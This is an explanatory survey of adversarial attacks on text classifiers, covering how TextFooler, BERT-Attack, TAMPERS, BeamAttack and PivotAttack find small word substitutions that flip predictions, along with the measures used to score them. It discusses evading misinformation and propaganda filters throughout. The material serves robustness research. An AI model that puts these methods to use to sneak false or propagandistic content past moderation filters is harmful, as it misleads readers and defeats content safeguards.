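# Generating and selecting adversarial text examples with the smallest change

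## Adversarial text examples and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial text example is a rewritten text that makes a text classifier change its answer although the correct answer stays the same. A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative, news items into topics, or sentences into propaganda and ordinary reporting. Researchers build adversarial examples to test how robust classifiers are, but people who want to evade a filter also have reason to build them. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a false alarm about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire at a power plant. A social media filter that blocks this message may let it through if "approaching" is changed to "coming".

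One family of attacks finds such texts by using a generative model to write many rewrites, or candidates, of one input. The attacker discards the candidates that don't change the answer of the classifier under attack, called the victim classifier. A selection rule then picks one of the rest, often the one that differs least from the original. Researchers usually compare these attacks with greedy word substitution, which replaces words one at a time and at each step chooses the replacement that most helps the attack.

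### The task as an optimisation problem

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which adding one letter to a film review changes its predicted label. The victim classifier, a version of the language model BERT trained on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Replacing "film" with "films" changes the predicted label to positive. A change from a correct label to an incorrect one is a flip.

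Let x be the original text, y its correct label, f the victim classifier and x′ a candidate. Let d(x, x′) be some measure of how far apart the two texts are, and let o be an imaginary oracle that always returns the label a text deserves. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y and o(x′) = y.

The problem comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the shortest vector r such that a neural network gave the image x + r a wrong label they had chosen, with every pixel value still in its permitted range. They could only approximate the solution, since the exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network. They didn't need an oracle to confirm the correct label, because the changes were so small that the altered image clearly showed the same thing as the original.

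The oracle condition matters for text, but no program can check it, so attackers replace it with other conditions. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) writes these conditions as functions C₁, C₂, …, each equal to 1 when the two texts are indistinguishable in one respect. Its definition applies the oracle only to the original text, so these conditions alone have to guarantee that y is still the correct label for x′.

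Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four groups: meaning, grammar, overlap of characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They illustrate them with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Changing it to "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning with a single word, while "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but still looks wrong. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) note in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that there is no general consensus on which constraints an attack should meet. Even a perfect check on meaning would not quite replace the oracle. Morris and colleagues point out that if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

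A text attack normally returns the smallest change it found, which may not be the smallest possible. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, includes minimal perturbation in its formal definition but acknowledges that this condition does not always hold. Small changes are preferred because they are presumed to preserve meaning. Zhao and Xu (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, expect texts with small perturbations to preserve the original meaning better. This is plausible on average, but the winter's day example shows that even the smallest possible edit can fail to preserve the meaning.

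### Why words do not allow small steps

An attacker with access to an image classifier can use its gradient, the list of numbers that tells how fast the classifier's error would grow if each pixel value rose a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

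Here J is the classifier's error on image x with correct label y, θ is the model's parameters, and η is the change to add to the image. Each pixel value changes by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. In the paper's best-known example, ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The attack works because the small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε.

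A word cannot be altered slightly, even though a model may represent it in a continuous space, as Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*. A small change to the vector for "film" gives a point that corresponds to no word, and the nearest real word is probably still "film". Some attacks search that space and then take the word nearest to the point they reach, but most work directly on words.

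The attacker has to search among a very large number of separate alternatives. If each of the ten words in the soundtrack review has 20 possible substitutes, keeping or replacing each word gives 21¹⁰ versions, about 17 trillion, not counting insertions, deletions or changes in word order. Since nobody can test them all, greedy substitution narrows the search by choosing one word at a time, while generation and selection uses a language model to propose a few dozen whole sentences worth testing.

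### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim classifier and can compute its gradients. The gradients show which words matter and in what direction the representation should move, but they do not directly identify a replacement word, for the reason just given. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the classifier's outputs. Each submitted text counts as one query.

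In a black-box attack, the attacker may see the classifier's scores or only its labels. Suppose a sentence scores 95 per cent for propaganda and an altered version scores 60 per cent. The scores show the attacker that the change helped, even though it did not flip the label. An attacker who sees only labels gets "propaganda" both times and learns very little from the failed query. Fursov and colleagues also describe blind attacks, which never query the victim classifier and are in effect a way to produce varied training text.

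Przybyła and colleagues argue that neither extreme fits a deployed content filter, because its owners keep the model private but outsiders can often guess its general design. Their benchmark, BODEGA, uses an intermediate "grey-box" setting, in which the attacker has the label, the score, a general description of the model and the training data. In one example, a small recurrent network labelled a 23-word text beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76 per cent certainty. A word-substitution attack tested 26 reformulations and changed one word, replacing "Despite" with "Given". The network then labelled the text as free of propaganda with 54.65 per cent certainty.

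An attacker without access to the victim model's gradients can also train a substitute classifier and search for adversarial examples on that. These examples may well fail on the victim. When Szegedy and colleagues took images of handwritten digits altered to fool one network and tested them on another, error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer or, in BODEGA, to make a classifier accept as credible the non-credible content it had correctly detected. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the prediction to any other label. BODEGA's untargeted setting also counts a change from a wrong label to the right one, which is not a flip in the sense above, so success rates from the two settings measure slightly different things.

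### Counting word edits

The simplest choice for d is a count of edits. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, defined the distance between two strings as the lowest total weight of the replacements, deletions and insertions that turn one into the other, and gave a method for computing it. They had misspelt words in mind and counted edits to characters. The same method gives the word edit distance when it is applied to words and every operation has a weight of 1.

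Suppose the review "this film is a quiet delight" is rewritten as "this quiet film is a joy". A position-by-position comparison counts five of the six words as different. This overstates the change, because three of those five words have only shifted by one place.

The method avoids this by solving all the smaller versions of the problem first. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the rewrite. The borders are simple: D(i, 0) = i, because i words have to go, and D(0, j) = j, because j words have to come in. Every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

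- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the original;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts word j of the rewrite;
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 0 if the two words are equal and plus 1 if one must replace the other.

| | (nothing) | this | quiet | film | is | a | joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| this | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| film | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
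| is | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| quiet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| delight | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first words match, so the entry for "this" against "this" is 0. The entry to its right is 1, because turning "this" into "this quiet" takes one insertion. "Film" then matches "film", so that entry copies the 1 from its upper left neighbour, and the entries for "is" and "a" do the same further down the diagonal. The bottom right entry compares "delight" with "joy". Reaching it from above gives 2 + 1, from the left 3 + 1, and along the diagonal 2 + 1. The smallest of these sums is 3, which is the word edit distance.

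Retracing the steps from that corner recovers the edits, and here two sets of three edits tie for the smallest. One inserts "quiet" after "this", deletes the later "quiet" and replaces "delight" with "joy", which is how a person would describe the change. Wagner and Fischer's retracing procedure checks for deletions first, so it returns the less natural set, which inserts "quiet", replaces the later "quiet" with "joy" and deletes "delight". Moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, although a reader may barely notice it.

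The running time grows with the product of the two lengths. The median film review in the IMDB collection is 161 words long, according to *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. For two reviews of that length, the method fills in about 26,000 entries, which is trivial for a computer. It also needs no queries, so an attacker can measure every candidate with almost no effort.

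Fursov and colleagues call this count the word error rate (WER), although in speech recognition that term normally means the count divided by the length of the reference text. They use WER to score a whole attack by its normalised accuracy drop, to which each input contributes 1/WER if the victim model's label changes and 0 if it does not. A successful one-word change therefore contributes 1, and a successful three-word change contributes 1/3.

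### Rates and measures of meaning

The perturbation rate is the share of an input's words that the attack changed. Changing one word gives a rate of 10 per cent in the ten-word soundtrack review, but 0.6 per cent in an IMDB review of median length. Rates are therefore easier to compare across texts of different length than raw counts. On single-sentence film reviews, Morris and colleagues measured an average rate of 18.9 per cent for the greedy attack TextFooler and 11.1 per cent after they tightened its constraints. The rate suits attacks that swap words one for one, but it is a poor measure of free rewriting because a strict count of changed input words would leave out insertions.

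Neither number depends on what the words mean. Embedding similarity is the most common attempt to account for meaning. A model turns each text, or each word, into a vector (an embedding), and the similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For single words, attackers often use embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart. For sentences, TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose similarities correlate at 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test set. A BERT model trained to measure sentence similarity reaches 0.865.

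A similarity score needs a threshold before it can serve as a constraint. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set theirs, choosing a cosine similarity of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences. The sentence threshold is so high because the original and altered sentences share most of their words, which alone keeps their cosine similarity close to 1.

BERTScore compares texts word by word instead of as wholes. A language model gives each word (or piece of a word) a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs each word of the candidate with the word of the original whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The average of these similarities is the precision, P. Pairing each word of the original with a word of the candidate in the same way gives the recall, R. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Replacing a word with a synonym or changing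 the word order lowers the score only slightly. An added word contributes only one low term to the average for P.

An entailment check is more specific. It uses a model trained for natural language inference, which takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For a candidate to be accepted as a paraphrase, each text should imply the other. "This film is a quiet delight" implies "this film is quiet", but the reverse does not follow because the shorter text has lost the praise. The inference model is itself a text classifier and can also make mistakes.

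Przybyła and colleagues combine several of these ideas in the BODEGA score, which multiplies three numbers:

BODEGA score = flip × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The first factor, called the confusion score, is 1 if the victim's decision changed and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another. They preferred it to BERTScore because it agrees better with human judgement and its training covered contradictions. For longer texts, they pair the sentences and average the scores. Character similarity is 1 minus the character edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. In the propaganda example, changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six character edits in a text of 131 characters, so this factor is about 0.95.

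The product avoids choosing a similarity threshold, which the benchmark's designers saw no principled way to set across different tasks. However, an attack's score is averaged over all inputs, with failures counted as 0, so a score of 0.5 could come from an attack that always succeeds with middling rewrites or from one that succeeds half the time with nearly perfect rewrites. The designers therefore also report the three components separately.

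### Two rewrites on which the measures disagree

The sentence "this film is not a quiet delight" has a word edit distance of 1 from the original, the smallest possible for any change, and a character similarity of 0.875, but it means the opposite. If a victim classifier now labels it "negative", the label is correct and the rewrite is not an adversarial example. In contrast, "what a calm and charming movie" is a fair paraphrase, but its word edit distance is 6 and its character similarity is at most a third. The only word it shares with the original is "a", and aligning the two sentences on that word would take more edits than replacing all six words.

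Any rule that picks the smallest edit distance will select the negation. An entailment check should reject the negation as a contradiction and may well accept the paraphrase. The BODEGA score can favor either one. Suppose BLEURT rated the negated sentence at 0.4 and the paraphrase at 0.9 (invented but reasonable figures). If both changed the victim's label, the negation would score 0.35 and the paraphrase no more than 0.30. The formula includes character similarity to credit near-invisible changes such as "ca||" for "call", but this also lowers the scores of faithful paraphrases.

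The same thing happens with real attack output. Among the rewrites that Fursov and colleagues present as similar in meaning, "flat, misguided comedy" has become "witty and misguide good comedy". These four word edits make a complaint read, clumsily, as a recommendation. A valid adversarial example has to flip the prediction and also meet the attack's stated constraints, so how much validity guarantees depends entirely on which of these measures the constraints use.

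### How one model produces many candidates

A typical language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding method is a rule for producing a text from these probabilities. The method determines how many different candidates the attacker gets from one input and how much they differ from it.

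The simplest control is temperature, written τ. The softmax divides each raw score by τ before it computes the probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

Suppose the model scores "film" at 2, "movie" at 1 and "picture" at 0 as the next word after "this", and ignore all other words. At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. They sharpen to 87, 12 and 2 at τ = 0.5 and flatten to 51, 31 and 19 at τ = 2. Fursov and colleagues note that a very high temperature approaches a uniform draw from the vocabulary, and a temperature near zero always gives the top choice. Their own model produces probabilities for every position of the sentence at once and draws a word for each, but temperature has the same effect. An attacker who uses a low temperature gets many duplicates, while a high temperature gives more varied sentences that make less sense.

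Nucleus sampling excludes the long tail of unsuitable words by drawing only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level p. It first rescales the probabilities in that set to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and τ = 1 in the example, "film" and "movie" have a combined probability of 91 per cent, so "picture" is excluded. The set may contain a single word when the model assigns it nearly all the probability, or hundreds when many continuations are reasonable.

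Both of these methods involve chance, so a second run gives different texts, whereas beam search is deterministic. It keeps the k best partial texts, extends each by every possible next token, ranks the results by their total probability, and again keeps the best k. The k finished texts are all highly probable, but they tend to be near-copies of one another, perhaps with "film" in one and "movie" in the next. If one fails to flip the prediction, the others are likely to fail as well.

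Diverse beam search was designed to reduce this repetition. It splits the k partial texts into groups and extends the groups in turn. Later groups incur a penalty for choosing a token that an earlier group has already chosen at the same position, so if the first group begins with "this film", the second is less likely to begin the same way. The size of the penalty is adjustable. At zero, all the groups return the same texts, and if the penalty is too large, the later groups end up with words that the model rates as poor.

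## TextFooler and other attacks that replace one word at a time

Attacks that generate whole sentences are usually compared with TextFooler, a greedy attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a simple baseline and tested it on classifiers of film reviews, business reviews and news. TextFooler needs the victim classifier's scores but not its gradients. It ranks the words and then replaces them in that order. Other greedy attacks have the same two stages but carry them out differently.

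### How TextFooler ranks and replaces words

TextFooler first measures how much the victim classifier relies on each word. It deletes the word, submits the shortened text, and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If F_y(x) is the score of the correct label y on text x, the importance of the word wᵢ is

I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ).

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes very common words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. This stage takes about 20 queries for a 20-word review.

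TextFooler then takes the most important word and does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the word, using embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart.
2. It discards those that an automatic tagger assigns to a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the sentence and discards those that push the sentence similarity below a threshold.
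4. It submits the surviving sentences to the victim classifier. If any of them flip the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.
5. If none do, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the model's prediction. Step 4 generates candidates and selects one on a small scale, but the candidates differ from one another in only one word, and the attack keeps every earlier replacement.

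Jin and colleagues describe step 3 as a comparison with the original text, but in their pseudocode the comparison is with the partly altered text from the previous step. An attack that follows the pseudocode could produce a text that passes every check but is far from the original.

One TextFooler example is the review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a recurrent network's prediction. The synonyms are reasonable, but the attack replaced three of the sentence's 12 words.

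Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent.

Without its sentence similarity check, TextFooler changed an average of 14.8 per cent of the words in a film review instead of 16.7, and used 131 queries instead of 166. The average sentence similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the check replaced it with "diction". A stricter condition on meaning can therefore make an attack change more words, because it rules out the replacements that affect the classifier most.

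### PWWS and BERT-Attack

PWWS, also from 2019, takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms. It ranks words by probability-weighted word saliency, the score it is named after, which combines the classifier's reliance on a word with the effect of its best available synonym. An important word with no useful synonym therefore moves down the list. Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) that PWWS still computes the order only once and then works down it.

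A dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. Zhao and Xu show how PWWS changed a review that praises "a good film with a solid pedigree" both in front of and behind the camera. It replaced "good film" with "commodity film" and "behind the camera" with "bum the camera", because it used synonyms for "good" as something for sale and "behind" as a part of the body.

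*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from the original BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and uses them to attack classifiers built by training BERT further. It ranks the words in a text by replacing each one with a placeholder instead of deleting it, then attacks only a limited share of the words at the top of the ranking.

BERT-Attack chooses replacements by running BERT on the intact sentence and taking the most probable words it predicts at each position. Leaving the original word visible favours predictions with a related meaning. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog". Leaving the sentence intact also means that a single run of BERT gives the candidates for every position. When BERT's vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and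 keeps the most plausible combinations.

These candidates suit the context better than dictionary synonyms, but words with opposite meanings often suit the same context. Yang and colleagues give the example of "the food was", which "good" and "bad" complete equally fluently. Li and colleagues filter out known antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers, but they acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words still pass the filter. In one of their better examples, changing "story" to "plot" in a long film review switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

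### What the early results showed

Both papers report attacks on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each collection. The table gives the success rate, the perturbation rate and the average number of queries. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Texts | Average length in words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 87%, 22.0%, 357 queries | 89%, 15.4%, 213 queries |
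| Yelp (business reviews) | about 155 | 93%, 13.9%, 827 queries | 95%, 4.1%, 273 queries |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 85%, 6.1%, 1,134 queries | 87%, 4.4%, 454 queries |
| Fake news | 885 | 80%, 11.7%, 4,403 queries | 84%, 1.1%, 1,558 queries |

The success rates are close, but BERT-Attack changed far fewer words on the longer texts. For a fake-news article of average length, the perturbation rates correspond to about 10 changed words for BERT-Attack and 104 for TextFooler. Part of the difference arises because BERT-Attack doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity while it searches. TextFooler also changed fewer words in the experiment without its sentence-similarity check.

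The fake-news averages also combine two attacks of unequal difficulty. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is what someone trying to get false news past a filter needs to do.

Zhao and Xu later ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack against the same BERT classifiers and averaged the results over five runs of 1,000 texts each. Their own attack, TAMPERS, is in the last column. Each cell gives the success rate and the perturbation rate.

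| Texts | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.1%, 8.7% | 98.2%, 5.1% | 96.5%, 6.6% | 99.6%, 2.3% |
| Yelp | 94.0%, 10.6% | 94.3%, 7.5% | 93.9%, 6.8% | 95.9%, 4.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 92.8%, 18.7% | 84.8%, 14.5% | 88.3%, 14.8% | 93.4%, 9.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.5%, 17.2% | 85.6%, 15.2% | 92.5%, 14.0% | 93.5%, 10.1% |

TextFooler's success rate on IMDB is 99.1 per cent in this comparison and 85 per cent in the original results, although both tests attacked BERT classifiers trained on film reviews. BERT-Attack's perturbation rate on IMDB is 50 per cent higher than in its own paper, and PWWS changed fewer words than BERT-Attack. Results from one paper are therefore a poor guide to how an attack would compare with those in another. TextFooler replaced at least as large a share of the words as the other attacks in the comparison on all four collections,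 so an attack can have a lower perturbation rate than TextFooler and still be far from the smallest possible change.

### Three replacements where two would do

A greedy attack can miss a smaller change even when its synonym list contains the words needed to make it, as an invented example shows. A classifier gives the review "a warm and clever film with superb acting" a score of 0.90 for "positive" and switches to "negative" below 0.50. Deleting "warm" lowers the score by 0.20, deleting "clever" by 0.15 and deleting "superb" by 0.10. Suppose the only usable replacements that affect the score are "tender" for "warm", "shrewd" for "clever" and "terrific" for "superb". The scores for all possible versions are as follows.

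| Words replaced | Score for "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | positive |
| warm | 0.72 | positive |
| clever | 0.76 | positive |
| superb | 0.81 | positive |
| warm, clever | 0.58 | positive |
| warm, superb | 0.46 | negative |
| clever, superb | 0.66 | positive |
| all three | 0.38 | negative |

TextFooler replaces "warm" first, which brings the score to 0.72. It then replaces "clever", the next word on its list, and the score falls to 0.58. Replacing a third word, "superb", takes the score below 0.50 and flips the label. The attack returns "a tender and shrewd film with terrific acting", with a word edit distance of 3 and a perturbation rate of 37.5 per cent. Replacing only "warm" and "superb" would also have flipped the label, with a distance of 2 and a rate of 25 per cent.

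The attack misses the pair because it measured each word's importance with all the other words still in place. Measured that way, "superb" contributes the least. Once "warm" is gone, the classifier relies on "superb" much more, and replacing it lowers the score by 0.26 instead of 0.09. Classifiers that combine words can easily behave like this, and a ranking computed only once can't account for the change.

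Testing every combination would work here because there are only eight versions, but most real texts have too many to test. Each attack below adds some limited search to a different part of the greedy method.

### Choosing the next word again at every step

Yang and colleagues let the order change as the attack proceeds. Their attack, BU-SPO, finds the best replacement for every word and tests each replacement alone. If none flips the label, it keeps the best combination so far and tries adding each of the other replacements to it. In the example, it would keep "tender" and then compare adding "shrewd" (0.58) with adding "terrific" (0.46). Adding "terrific" flips the label, so the attack finishes with two replacements.

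This takes more queries because the attack tests all the remaining words at every step. It can still miss the smallest change. Suppose the last two pairs in the table swap scores, so that only replacing "clever" and "superb" together gets to 0.46. An attack that keeps only its best partial result still starts with "warm", the strongest single replacement. No pair that includes "warm" flips the label, so the attack again needs three replacements instead of two.

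BU-SPO also replaces common two-word phrases as units. An attack that handles the words separately may turn "high school" into "tall school", while BU-SPO replaces it with "secondary school". In one test, a recurrent network labelled a news item about executive pay as business with 66.68 per cent certainty. Replacing "New York" with "Empire State" changed the label to science and technology. Another replacement, "AFP", also changed the label, but BU-SPO used "Empire State" because its sentence similarity was higher, at 0.9877 compared with 0.9724.

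Besides WordNet, BU-SPO draws on HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Yang and colleagues report that it succeeds more often than existing attacks on IMDB, AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, and changes fewer words. But some of the replacements they allow are hard to defend as synonyms, such as "data mining" for "machine learning". The attack can also replace the name of a person, place or organisation with the most frequent name of the same type in texts with other labels. This may well flip the predicted label with a single edit, but it also changes who or what a news item is about.

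### Restoring words after the label has flipped

TAMPERS, the attack by Zhao and Xu, starts with an ordinary greedy attack and then tries to undo some of its replacements. It ranks words by the largest score drop that any of their replacements causes, so a word without an effective replacement doesn't rank highly. It takes up to 50 candidates per word from WordNet and HowNet and replaces words in order until the label flips. The result is a set of, say, five replaced words.

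TAMPERS then restores the least important of the five and looks for new replacements for the other four that still flip the label. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines its best results. The search begins with ten versions of the text, each with randomly chosen replacements in the four positions. TAMPERS scores each version by how far it lowers the correct label's probability. The next generation keeps the best two and adds eight new versions, which mix replacements from two of the best five and occasionally include a new word from the candidate lists. If any version flips the label, TAMPERS restores another word and starts a new search with three positions. Otherwise, it stops after at most 100 generations and returns the last version that flipped the label.

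The results above suggest that greedy attacks often change more words than they need to. On IMDB, TAMPERS had a perturbation rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for the best of the three greedy attacks, and its success rate was slightly higher. The reduction was smaller on short reviews, where greedy attacks make fewer unnecessary replacements. On SST-2, TextFooler also had a slightly higher success rate than TAMPERS.

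TAMPERS can still miss the smallest change. With the original scores in the example, it starts with all three words replaced and first tries to restore "superb", the least important. No version with only "warm" and "clever" replaced flips the label, so TAMPERS stops and returns the three-word change. Trying to restore each word in turn would have found a two-word change, because the label stays flipped when "clever" is restored and only "warm" and "superb" are replaced. TAMPERS restores words in a fixed order and stops at its first failure, so its second stage has a weakness similar to the greedy first stage's.

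Zhao and Xu report running times instead of query counts. TAMPERS took 98.4 seconds on average to attack an IMDB review, compared with 1,495 and 2,477 seconds for two older attacks that search all the replaceable words from the start. They acknowledge that TAMPERS needs many queries because every restored word starts a new genetic search. With their settings, one unsuccessful search can score about 800 new texts, nearly as many as TextFooler scores on average for an entire Yelp review.

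Their examples also show that an attack with a low perturbation rate may still change a review's meaning. For the review of the film with "a solid pedigree", TextFooler made five replacements, including "newsweek" for "front". TAMPERS made only one, but it turned "A good film" into "A harmless film", which is faint praise at best. In a longer review, TAMPERS changed "A masterful production" to "A tyrannical preparation" and "terribly well done" to "atrociously so done". These edits leave most of the review intact but damage the phrases that express the reviewer's opinion.

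### BeamAttack and the option to leave a word alone

BeamAttack carries forward several partly altered texts, as beam search does in text generation, while a greedy attack carries forward only one. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) developed their version, described in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, for a competition on attacking misinformation classifiers, where it came second. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) evaluated it further in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* and presented it as an extension of a 2023 attack with the same name.

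BeamAttack works through the words in order of importance. For each word, it uses RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to find the b most plausible replacements in context. It also considers keeping the word or deleting it. It applies these options to each of the k texts it has kept so far, ranks the results by how far they move the classifier towards the wrong label, and keeps the best k. Once at least h texts change the classifier's label, it returns the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original.

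Because BeamAttack can leave a word unchanged, it can move past an important word that has no useful replacement. In the example, a beam of two is enough to find the smaller change, ignoring deletion. After considering "clever", BeamAttack keeps one text with both "warm" and "clever" replaced and another with only "warm" replaced. Replacing "superb" in either text flips the label, so the attack finds both a three-word change and a two-word change. The similarity score would probably favour the two-word change.

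If the last two pairs swap scores, a beam of two fails. The text with only "clever" replaced scores 0.76, which ranks it third at that stage, so BeamAttack drops it before reaching "superb". A beam of three would keep it and find the pair. A wider beam needs more queries but makes such misses less likely. Only a beam wide enough to keep everything would rule them out.

Deletion is useful when no replacement confuses the classifier, but it can leave a sentence ungrammatical. To measure each word's importance, the attack can either hide the word, as BERT-Attack does, or use LIME. LIME submits many altered versions of the text and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. The model's weights show which words matter. Fazla and colleagues limited LIME to 500 samples per text to save queries, but that is still more than the average number of queries BERT-Attack uses for an entire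 IMDB review.

Fazla and colleagues tested BeamAttack on BODEGA's tasks and on messages about COVID-19. They attacked three classifiers: a recurrent network, BERT and a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. In the competition, any change in the classifier's decision counted as a success. They report a success rate of over 99 per cent in their abstract, but 97.16 per cent, or 6,503 successful examples, in their later analysis. Rumours on Twitter were the hardest to attack, with success rates of 80 per cent against BERT and 87 per cent against RoBERTa. On the same data, BERT-Attack's success rates were 44 and 41 per cent.

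About 36 per cent of the successful examples replaced only one word. The average substitution rate for news articles was 4.8 per cent, or about 15 words in an article of average length (314 words).

The search behind these results required many queries. To attack BERT on propaganda texts, Fazla and colleagues used a beam of 60 and 80 suggestions per word, so BeamAttack may have to score 4,800 texts for each word it considers. That is more than TextFooler needed on average for an entire fake-news article. On rumours, BeamAttack used roughly twice as many queries against BERT as a genetic attack did. The competition placed no limit on queries.

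The competition organisers also had people judge some of the results. The judges classed only 7 per cent of BeamAttack's examples as preserving the original meaning, 63 per cent as changing it and 30 per cent as nonsense. The judged examples all came from the fact-checking task, and 96 per cent targeted the RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks, so they do not represent all of the attack's output. But they show that an attack can have a high success rate and still produce very few usable adversarial examples.

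In one case, BeamAttack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", which is grammatical but absurd. RoBERTa suggests words that fit the gap, whatever the original word meant, and BeamAttack then favours those that move the classifier most. A wide beam gives it more unsuitable words to choose from. BLEURT selects only among the texts left at the end of the search, when any good paraphrase may already have been dropped.

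### PivotAttack: labels only and a limit of 100 queries

All the attacks so far need scores to tell whether a replacement has helped. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only labels and can submit at most 100 texts. Many earlier label-only attacks start from a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original. PivotAttack starts from the original and looks for a small set of words that keep the prediction from changing.

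To test such a set S, PivotAttack keeps its words fixed, alters others at random and checks how often the label survives. The retention precision is

p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random alteration of x that preserves S.

In one film review, keeping only "great" preserved the label most often, but not often enough to pass the 0.85 threshold. Keeping both "great" and "character" passed it, so these two words became the pivot set. The attack then tries to flip the label by replacing them, without scores for individual replacements.

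PivotAttack can estimate p_S only by querying the model. It uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among several options, to focus on the sets for which more evidence could change the choice. It may use up to 80 of its 100 queries on this. If initial tests suggest that the label hardly ever changes, it abandons the text. Otherwise, it takes 50 near-synonyms for each pivot word and gives priority to those that keep the sentence closest to the original. It also limits the perturbation rate to exclude conspicuous rewrites.

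The bandit algorithm is formally guaranteed to find a set whose retention precision is within ε of the best available, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the result is guaranteed only to be within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 15 per cent. This guarantee is almost meaningless, so any case for the method has to come from the experiments.

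The attacked models included BERT and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose language model. Qwen2.5 was either prompted with instructions alone or fine-tuned on the task. The table gives the success rate and perturbation rate for each.

| Texts | BERT | Qwen2.5, instructions only | Qwen2.5, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7%, 1.0% | 16.1%, 1.0% | 3.9%, 1.6% |
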